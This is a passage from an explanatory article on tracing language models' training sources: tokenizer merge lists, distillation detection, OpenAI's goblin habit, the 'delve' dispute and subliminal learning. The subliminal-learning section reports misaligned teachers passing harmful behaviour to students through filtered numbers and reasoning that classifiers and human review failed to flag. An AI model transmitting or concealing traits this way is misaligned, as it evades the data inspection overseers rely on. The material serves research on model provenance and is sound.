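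They tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes. With five natural languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers), it was about 1.3 points, compared with roughly 20 for random guessing. These estimates are far more precise than any Luo and colleagues achieved, but the samples came from the same collections as the training text. When the researchers replaced web samples with Wikipedia articles in a ten-language test, the typical error grew from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

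GPT-3.5's tokenizer was trained on an estimated 63% code, and GPT-4o's on an estimated 39% non-English text. The first two versions of Claude appear to share a tokenizer, trained on an estimated 58% code and 17% books. But a tokenizer's training mix can differ from the model's. Hayase and colleagues estimated that LLaMA-1's tokenizer was trained on 23% books and 11% web pages, whereas the model's published mix is 4.5% books and 82% web pages. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate mix with more books because books use more standard vocabulary.

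A developer may not have trained its model's tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with the 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and adds about 28,000, so most of its merge list is evidence about OpenAI's data rather than Meta's. Ettinger and colleagues also derived Olmo 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's. Anyone who used it to estimate the training mix would conclude that Olmo 3 trained mostly on code, when code made up about 7% of its pretraining data.

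Developers could also remove this evidence by releasing a tokenizer's vocabulary without its merge list, because the vocabulary alone doesn't record the order of the merges. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that merge lists are unnecessary for running a model. The vocabulary can still help show whether a tokenizer learned from one particular dataset. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests for this and finds that the best evidence is rare tokens that occur in that dataset. Shuffling the merges barely affects this test, but deleting the rare tokens weakens it. Even then, their absence can leave a pattern that an investigator can look for.

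## Telling which other model a model learned from

Some of the text in a model's post-training comes from other models. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, documented that it fine-tuned OLMo 2 on answers from GPT-4o. Other developers have a reason not to disclose this, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. An investigator who suspects such distillation usually gives the student model and several possible teachers the same prompts, then compares their answers.

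### The habits of chat models

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% by chance. Much of the difference between models is in vocabulary. A classifier was still right 88.9% of the time after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer. "Certainly" and "overall" were typical of GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" were typical of Claude. The differences also go beyond word choice, since accuracy was still 91.4% after another model had paraphrased every answer.

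A student model can inherit these habits. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen 2.5 base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o

Mansour and Heckel found a pair of models that was much harder to separate. They gave seven models prompts from OpenHermes, a public fine-tuning dataset, and trained a small classifier to tell each pair apart. This worked fairly well for every pair except DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, where the classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time. With 800 test answers, that is no different from guessing. A much stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time.

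The two models were much easier to tell apart on prompts from two other datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat. On UltraChat prompts, Sun and colleagues separated them with 97.2% accuracy, although this was still the lowest score among their ten pairs.

Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek may have fine-tuned V3 on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. To check that such training could make a model harder to tell from GPT-4o, they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 of the prompts. On new OpenHermes prompts, the strong classifier's accuracy in telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%.

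The experiment confirms that distillation makes a student harder to tell from its teacher, but it doesn't rule out other causes of the same effect. Mansour and Heckel tested the fine-tuned Qwen only on OpenHermes prompts, so they don't know whether it would have been easier to recognise on Alpaca or UltraChat, as DeepSeek-V3 was. They present their conclusion as a hypothesis, and the evidence doesn't support anything stronger.

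### Borrowing or a common source

New Testament scholars have a similar difficulty, called the synoptic problem. Matthew, Mark and Luke share a lot of wording. The most popular view is that Matthew and Luke both used two sources, Mark and a lost text called Q. Other scholars think Luke used Matthew directly, which makes Q unnecessary. The sayings that only Matthew and Luke share can't show which theory is right, because both theories predict them.

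Small details are more useful. When Jesus' captors mock him, Matthew and Luke both include the question "Who is it that struck you?", which is missing from Mark. This match is hard to explain if Luke never saw Matthew, though a copyist could have added the question to one gospel from the other. Other details suggest who copied whom. Mark calls the ruler Herod a king. Matthew first uses Herod's correct title, tetrarch, but later calls him a king. An author correcting Mark might well slip back into Mark's wording, and the change of title is harder to explain if Matthew didn't use Mark.

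For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, there are at least four explanations to separate:

| Explanation | What an investigator should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on GPT-4o's answers | V3 resembles GPT-4o much more after that training than before it |
| Both models learned from a third source | Both also resemble that source |
| The web already contained many chatbot answers | V3's base model already resembles GPT-4o, as do other models trained on web text from the same period |
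| Both developers rewarded similar answers | The models share useful habits, such as clear headings, but few pointless ones |

The difference between the prompt sets counts against the last two explanations, since web text and similar rewards should have made the models alike on Alpaca and UltraChat prompts too. The difference doesn't count against a third source, because OpenHermes comes with its own model-written answers. If an older OpenAI model wrote many of those answers, a student trained on them could resemble GPT-4o without being trained on any of GPT-4o's text.

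Two models can resemble each other very strongly because they learned from a common source, so strong resemblance is clearly not enough to show that one learned from the other. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Neither model had learned from the other, yet they could be told apart with only 59.8% accuracy, which made them harder to separate than Qwen and its actual teacher in Mansour and Heckel's experiment. The two studies used different prompts and amounts of training, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

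### Nearest models and family trees

Sun and colleagues also tried to find which other model each model most resembles. For each of six models (the five chat models and Microsoft's Phi-4), they trained a classifier on the other five and then gave it the sixth model's answers. The classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and it usually chose ChatGPT for Claude's and Gemini's answers too.

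This classifier has to choose one of the five models, even if the sixth learned from none of them. Its choices also don't show which of two models learned from the other. It assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, but GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT in this test, came out before Phi-4 and can't have learned from it. Phi-4 may have learned from GPT-4o instead, since its developers used a lot of synthetic text, or both models may resemble a third.

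Lists of the words that each model overuses could be used to draw a family tree, with models that share more of these words on neighbouring branches. The tree would summarize resemblance conveniently, but it would have the same weaknesses when used as evidence that one model learned from another. Two students of one teacher would look closely related, and so might two models whose developers rewarded the same style. A tree also gives each model a single parent, although developers often combine answers from several teachers.

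### Comparing a student with its earlier version

*Who Taught You That?* (2025) set out the task of picking a student model's teacher from a list of candidates. It found two obvious methods unreliable: measuring how similar the student's output is to each candidate's, and checking which candidate gives the student's output the highest probability.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tried the reverse, checking which candidate's answers the student itself finds most probable. This fails because some text is easy for any model to predict. They therefore compare the student with a reference, ideally the same model before the suspected distillation:

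score of teacher T = average of [log p(y | x, student) − log p(y | x, reference)]

Here y is T's answer to prompt x, and the average is over tokens and then over prompts. Suppose the average log probability of teacher A's answers is −0.9 in the reference and −0.8 in the student, while that of teacher B's answers is −1.6 in the reference and −1.2 in the student. The student still assigns A's answers a higher probability, but the log probability of B's answers has risen four times as much, so B is more likely to be the teacher. This increase resembles the counterfactual effect of a source, except that the reference and the student may also differ in other ways.

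Rawat and colleagues tested the method on 19 students they had trained, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers. Each student's probabilities alone identified the teacher for only two of the 19. Comparing each student with its earlier version identified the teacher for all 19. In a separate run with one small student, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of the three teachers.

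The method also identified the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the method failed for all seven models. This is a serious limitation because the developers of many commercial models hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than picking the most likely one. The researchers set a minimum lead that the top candidate needed over the runner-up. The threshold that worked best on their own students was right 85.5% of the time on those students, but only 53.6% of the time on the seven public models, where guessing would give 50%. Refitting the threshold on the other public models raised this to 92.9%, but refitting requires other students whose teacher is already known.

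Rawat and colleagues then examined three models from 2025 whose teachers are unknown:

- **QwQ-32B.** Compared with a preview version from November 2024, this model had moved furthest toward DeepSeek-R1. R1 came out in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March, so the dates fit. A third model that taught both could have had the same effect.
- **DeepSeek-R1.** OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also seemed to share o1's habit of using unusual Unicode characters. On the researchers' measure of this habit, four students trained on o1's text scored between 0.057 and 0.073, and R1 scored 0.937. A score 13 times that of the highest known student suggests that something besides distillation affected it, perhaps the older DeepSeek model that served as the reference.
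- **GPT-OSS.** R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. OpenAI had released no suitable earlier version of this model, so the researchers used the much older GPT-2 XL as the main reference and consider the result highly uncertain.

The researchers call these findings preliminary. One of them, Bob Rotsted, works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, so it would be especially useful for an independent group to repeat the R1 test.

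### Sentence patterns that outlast later training

An investigator often has no earlier version and can see only the student's text. Jang, Kim and colleagues designed a method for this case in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026). Like Daks and Clark, they count sequences of three to five parts of speech. They average the counts over each candidate's answers to form its profile. They drop the 15% of sequences whose frequency varies least between candidates, then measure how far each of the student's answers is from each profile.

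Some candidates write in such an ordinary way that every model looks close to them. The researchers correct for this with

Z(T) = average over prompts of [dᵢ(T) − mᵢ(T)] / s(T)

where dᵢ is the distance from the student's answer on prompt i to T's profile, mᵢ is the average distance for the other candidates' answers, and s is the spread of those distances. The lowest Z marks the likeliest teacher. Suppose a student is 0.30 from A and 0.25 from B. If other models are usually 0.40 from A and 0.24 from B, with a spread of 0.05 for both, then A scores −2 and B scores 0.2. The student is unusually close to A, although B is nearer.

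Jang and colleagues tested this on twelve public models that other developers had made from two of DeepSeek's R1 students. All twelve had been trained further, ten of them without any new text from R1. The table shows how many models each method traced to R1 on two sets each of mathematics and conversation prompts.

| Method | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues' sentence patterns | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
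| Change in probability since before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Change in probability since after distillation | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| An earlier classifier based on sentence patterns | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |

If an investigator mistakes an already distilled model for the original, the comparison measures only the later training and usually misses R1, as the third row shows.

The perfect score covers a narrow set of models, because all twelve come from the same two parent models and the same teacher, R1, which was always on the list of candidates. To test what happens when the true teacher is missing from the list, the researchers used two groups of 19 newly distilled students, one trained on mathematics and the other on conversations. With the teacher on the list, the method identified it for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. With the teacher removed,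 the method correctly named no model in every case.

The method did much worse when the list included close relatives of the teacher. Critics have the same difficulty with J and E. An investigator may be able to identify the model family a student learned from, but not which member. A student can also have more than one teacher. Dream-7B moved toward both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after its developers trained it on text from both.

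A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can make it impossible to identify an earlier teacher. A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text with no visible sign of them. Rawat and colleagues raise the unsolved problem of which model such a test would identify if one model wrote the training text and a second rewrote it.

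### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test, without analyzing style, whether one model is a modified copy of another, such as a fine-tuned version released under a different name. The test works because models tend to retain recent training text slightly better than older text. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, compares this effect to a palimpsest, a reused manuscript that still shows faint traces of earlier writing.

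Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random. To find out whether model B comes from model A, an investigator takes texts from A's training data and calculates

ρ = rank correlation between [log p(xᵢ | B) − log p(xᵢ | reference)] and tᵢ

where tᵢ is the position of text xᵢ in A's training. The reference is an unrelated model, which corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. If B has nothing to do with A's training run, B's probabilities can't depend on A's random order, and ρ should be close to zero.

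The correlations are usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. With n texts, a correlation of ρ is about ρ√n standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore one standard error from zero with 10,000 texts, which is too little to distinguish it from chance, but ten with a million texts, which chance would almost never produce.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, a correlation so strong had at most about a one in 100 million probability of arising by chance. The clearest failures were small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also showed that one Pythia model was apparently mislabelled. According to its documentation, it had learned from a version of the data without duplicates, but its probabilities followed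 the order of the version with duplicates.

Unlike a comparison of style, the order test can distinguish copying from a common source. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two Pythia models that had trained separately on nearly the same data. The two scored 0.798 on a measure of how often their outputs match. One of them scored only 0.771 against a fine-tuned copy of itself, so an investigator relying on resemblance would have mistaken the separately trained model for the closer relative. The order test avoids this error because the two training runs used different random orders of the data. Like Matthew's lapse into "king", a shared order is evidence of copying because nobody would have reproduced it on purpose.

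The main obstacle is access. The investigator needs the order of A's training data, which few developers publish, and B's probabilities or a way to estimate them from repeated queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose just the order of its Wikipedia articles. They estimate that a typical test would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. When only a sample of B's text was available, the simpler version of the test needed more than a million tokens to give even moderate evidence about an unmodified model. Another version needed only a few hundred tokens, but it requires retraining copies of A on reshuffled data, and the researchers tried it mostly on very small models.

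The test also addresses a different question from the one about DeepSeek-V3. A developer can train a model on GPT-4o's answers without having its parameters, and those answers carry very little information about the order of GPT-4o's own training data. Potts reports that in pilot experiments the test detected distillation only when the student had learned from an enormous amount of the teacher's text, possibly as much as the teacher's whole training set.

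A developer can instead add an arbitrary pattern, called a watermark, to its model's answers and look for it in suspected students. Like the order of the training data, a secret watermark is unlikely to appear by coincidence or because two developers had similar goals. It could still reach a student indirectly, through answers that other people posted online. Rawat and colleagues note that later training can often weaken or remove watermarks. A watermark also can't help with answers collected before the developer introduced it.

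## Tracing a particular behaviour to its source

An investigator may want to explain a single habit of a model rather than identify everything the model learned from. In 2026 OpenAI traced a tendency to overuse the word "goblin" to a particular reward in training. Researchers have studied the overuse of "delve" much more, but nobody has established its cause. In experiments on subliminal learning, models acquired preferences, and even harmful behaviour, from lists of numbers with no visible trace of either.

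### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1, then a new model in ChatGPT, addressed them with odd familiarity. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff then checked the model for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI saw little reason to worry.

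With GPT-5.4 the words became more common still, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added standing instructions to the conversation. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality asked for an enthusiastic mentor who used language playfully. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses, for Nerdy and for everything else, gives the ratio of the two rates:

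(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The word was about 78 times as frequent under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere. Users who choose that personality may talk about fantasy games more often, which may explain some of the difference, but subject matter alone seems unlikely to produce so large a ratio.

OpenAI next looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither, which is a good way to rule out differences in subject. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

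OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. At least 21 datasets are needed to produce 76.2%, with 16 of them favouring the creature words. If the words made no difference to the score, 16 or more of 21 datasets would favour them about 1.3% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher if Codex checked many rewards and picked the most suspicious. The goblin answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. Training would have made the word more common either way.

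This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it did not explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. OpenAI tracked the words through training with and without the instructions and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. A habit can spread this way and still look confined to one setting. Suppose "goblin" appeared 78 times per million responses under Nerdy and once per million elsewhere. If both rates tripled, to 234 and 3, Nerdy's share of all mentions would remain two-thirds.

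PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI that vary more by personality. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two finished models, which may differ in many ways, so they don't contradict what OpenAI saw during training. But they suggest that the habit spread much further under some personalities than others.

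Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned copies of two small models on answers that always included "goblin", giving each copy one of 15 system prompts, and then tested every copy under the other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. With some other training prompts, it stayed mostly confined to the prompt used in training. Averaged over three of the training prompts, the word was 63.5 percentage points more frequent under the training prompt than under the others. Across four behaviours, a habit tended to stay more confined when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default (correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). The experiment trained the models on example answers rather than with a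 reward, but it makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit because developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were justified. When answers are reused this way, goblins in the data are partly a result of the habit, so the dataset with the most goblins may not be where the habit began.

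OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits OpenAI's explanation, though a second, unknown cause would fit too. The fall in March is evidence only that the Nerdy instructions brought out the habit. Retraining the same model without the reward would have been a much better test of whether the reward caused the habit, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Its explanation is still probably right, because the reward favoured the words and was tied to the Nerdy personality, where they were by far the most common.

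### What outsiders could have worked out

The public learned about the goblins partly from an instruction OpenAI had added to Codex, which told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog in late April. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, then published a chart of how often successive GPT models used such words. The post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected early guesses about the cause. One was that goblin imagery belonged to a particular style of writing, and that training had exaggerated a few raters' taste for it. This was close to OpenAI's explanation, but nobody outside the company could have shown that it was better than the other guesses.

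| Finding | Could an outsider have established it? |
|---|---|
| Newer models used creature words more often | Yes, with a large sample of answers from each model |
| The habit was strongest under Nerdy | Yes, by asking the same questions under each personality, but the shares of 2.5% and 66.7% came from OpenAI's records |
| A reward favoured the creature words | No |
| During training, the words also became more common without the Nerdy instructions | No, though an outsider could compare finished models |
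| The fine-tuning data contained many creature words | No |

Even the first finding requires a lot of text. Suppose the older model used "goblin" in one answer in 10,000 and the newer one used it 175% more often. In 10,000 answers from each, the expected counts would be one for the older model and about three for the newer one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 answers from each, the expected counts would be 10 and about 28, which are nearly three standard errors apart.

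An investigator also has to test for a behaviour in the kind of answer where it appears. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked several GPT models for a creature beginning with "g", a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", and a fantasy topic to discuss. Without the Codex instructions, GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin in ten answers to each question, while GPT-5.2 gave "goblin" as its favourite word eight times out of ten. The paper took these results as evidence against the theory that training on human feedback had caused the habit. But the habit was to use goblins as metaphors in longer answers, and questions that ask for a single word may not bring it out.

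Nobody knows exactly when the habit began. OpenAI first saw it clearly after the launch of GPT-5.1 but says it may have started earlier. Users had apparently noticed goblins as early as April 2025, months before Willison nicknamed GPT-5 his "Research Goblin" that September, which some readers thought might be the origin. The reward can't explain why the model wrote its first goblin metaphors, which may come from fantasy fiction, programmers' slang or something else in the pretraining text.

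### The dispute over "delve"

The word "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research, in 2020 and 14.38 times per million in 2024. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had GPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and it used "delves" 183 times per million words. Scientists' use of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the rise, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT used the word so much.

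A popular explanation is that "delve" came from African workers who helped to train the model. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes a 2024 *Guardian* article by the journalist Alex Hern. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the US, and that the workers had written example inputs and outputs in their own English.

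Juzek and Ward first checked whether ChatGPT was repeating its pretraining text. In scientific papers on arXiv, news, PubMed and Wikipedia, "delves" never exceeded 3.2 uses per million words, so these kinds of text are an unlikely source. They then compared national varieties of English in the International Corpus of English and found none in which "delve" and 20 other overused words were especially common.

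That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most of the national collections have only about a million words. Suppose "delve" occurs once per million words in British English and three times in Nigerian English. The British collection would contain about one example and the Nigerian collection about three. But a collection with a true rate of one per million would contain three or more 8% of the time by chance, so even a threefold difference could easily go unnoticed.

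Ugwuanyi used a larger collection of online news. There, "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence doesn't support Hern's claim. The evidence does count against treating "delve" as distinctively Nigerian, but Hern compared Nigeria with England and the US rather than with Malaysia, and wrote about business English rather than news. The collection also includes text from after 2022, when journalists could have used ChatGPT. The overall rate of "delve into" rose from at most 1.69 per million words in 2018–2022 to 4.68 in 2023.

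Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer text with the overused words. In the 2024 study, 201 participants from India chose between pairs of abstracts. Overall, they slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. When "delve" was in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other version. Participants may already have learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT, in which case their choices don't show what raters thought of the word in 2022.

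Juzek and Ward's later experiment found a slight preference for words that a tuned Llama model favours. They recruited 90% of the participants from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. They left out "delve" and other notorious words to avoid the same problem, so the result can't show whether African raters like "delve". They also didn't include a group from Britain or the US, so the result can't show that the preference depends on dialect. They suggest that age may matter instead, or that raters in a hurry treat certain words as a sign of quality.

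Neither experiment tested the route that Hern described, because both were about ranking answers rather than writing examples. Someone could prefer abstracts without "delve" and still use the word when writing. The theory that annotators' English caused the habit is plausible but unproven, and settling it would require OpenAI to release the examples and rankings behind GPT-3.5 and some information about who produced them.

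"Delve" is also a poor sign that ChatGPT wrote a particular text. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham said that "delve" in an email showed that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school. ChatGPT's word use has also changed. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049.

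Having the training data would not necessarily settle such a dispute. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick a word, and 46% of their answers were "serendipity". The fine-tuning data for Olmo is public, and the word occurs in only 395 of its 2.15 million examples. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose the word in 199 valid answers, but the fine-tuned version chose it 14% of the time. Fine-tuning on this data evidently made the model more likely to choose the word, but the word's frequency in the data does little to explain why.

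One possible source is a simulated tool in the data that returns random words. It returns "serendipity" most often, but only 21 times, and Parikh has not shown that those examples had any effect. Fine-tuning may also have brought out preferences that the base model already had. When Parikh gave base models about six popular answers to each of 96 questions, they ranked the most popular answer first for 56–68% of the questions, compared with 17% by chance.

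### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

With "goblin" and "delve", the investigators at least knew which word to look for. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can acquire a behaviour from text that has nothing to do with it. They later published the work in *Nature*. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct the teacher model to love owls.
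2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. This control matters because training on numbers could by itself change how a model answers questions about animals. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

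Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues started with a teacher they had made misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data, and the student still became misaligned. In another version, the training text was worked reasoning for mathematics problems. The researchers kept only text that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment, but students of the misaligned teacher still gave harmful answers, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

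The researchers looked for hidden references to the traits in the training text. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the text, and showed models examples in a prompt to see whether they would pick up the traits. None of these methods reliably detected the traits.

They also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output will differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output depends on the parameters. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

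Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and normally moves at least slightly toward it. The argument holds whatever the input is about, but it requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, because otherwise Δ and J would describe two different models. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how strongly the student will acquire a preference for owls.

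### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced GPT-4.1 nano students but not Qwen2.5 students. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same earlier version.

Later experiments suggest that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small base models whose starting parameters and training data they could vary separately. They gave teacher models a favourite animal, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and counted how many students assigned that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows how far those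 successful students exceeded their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
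| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

So many successes would rarely occur by chance, even in the bottom row. But the typical increase between different models was tiny, and Tang and colleagues note that the largest increases in Pythia often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

Work on larger models gives similar results. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that was told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated questions. Training on these answers raised a Qwen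 student's letter-counting accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 in a second version of the experiment. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a certain direction, and researchers can imitate the instruction by adding that shift, called a steering vector. Adding a model's own vector reliably helped it predict text it had written under the instruction, but vectors worked less reliably on another model's text. Traits that the vector could not produce also did not pass to student models. Tang and colleagues found a similar link in their models, but it disappeared once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

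Researchers also disagree about whether the training technique matters. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters. However, Tang and colleagues observed the effect when they adjusted all of Pythia's parameters.

The numbers sometimes contain a measurable pattern. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then replaced every number in an ordinary model's lists with a random draw at those frequencies. The new lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. A classifier might therefore recognise some teachers' lists, but an investigator who began with a student's preference for owls would have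 no reason to check how often particular numbers appeared in its training data.

In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the training text itself by continuing ordinary documents, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, even though the researchers had removed text that mentioned the animal. Much of the effect came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. An investigator with the complete training text but not those probabilities would find nothing that explained the preference.

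The student's parameters may be a better place to look. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a hidden trait from the parameters of a single trained model, which worked for nearly every student tested. Such a method requires access to the parameters, which developers of commercial models rarely provide.

### Influence and resemblance

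A source can therefore influence behaviour without leaving a signature. The owl experiments show this most clearly, because the researchers chose the training text themselves and trained control students on similar lists. The Sumerian tale of Huwawa similarly shaped the Epic of Gilgamesh without leaving any of its lines there. The parallel is rough, because a reader who knows the tale can recognise its story in the epic, while nothing in a list of numbers resembles a preference for owls.

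A signature is not sufficient to trace a behaviour to its source either. The letter-counting answers improved only the Qwen student, although the other models learned from the same wording. A matching word may also have reached the model from somewhere else, just as "in that very day" in Deuteronomy 32:48 may be a redactor's imitation of P. Finding "goblin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data did not by itself show that those examples had caused the habit.

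Wording is most useful for deciding what to investigate. OpenAI could search for a cause because it had an unusual word to count and a setting where the word was common. To confirm a suspected cause, an investigator has to retrain the model without it, or estimate the result of doing so, and check whether the behaviour changes. The investigator also can't rule out a source just because its text doesn't resemble the behaviour, especially if a model with the same base wrote it.

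## Checking an attribution against the training data

Someone with access to a model's training can test a suspected source in ways that don't depend on resemblance. The strongest check is to retrain the model without the source, followed by estimating what retraining would do, looking for the effects of markers planted in the data beforehand, searching the training text, and examining the model's internal activity. Biblical critics can't observe how the compiler would have assembled the Pentateuch without E. They can only do a version of the search, by comparing Genesis with other surviving books.

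### Retraining without the source

Suppose a model opens 2% of its answers with a compliment, and a version retrained without a forum dataset does so in 0.5%. The counterfactual effect of the dataset is

log 0.02 − log 0.005 = log 4 ≈ 1.39

so the forum data made compliments four times as common.

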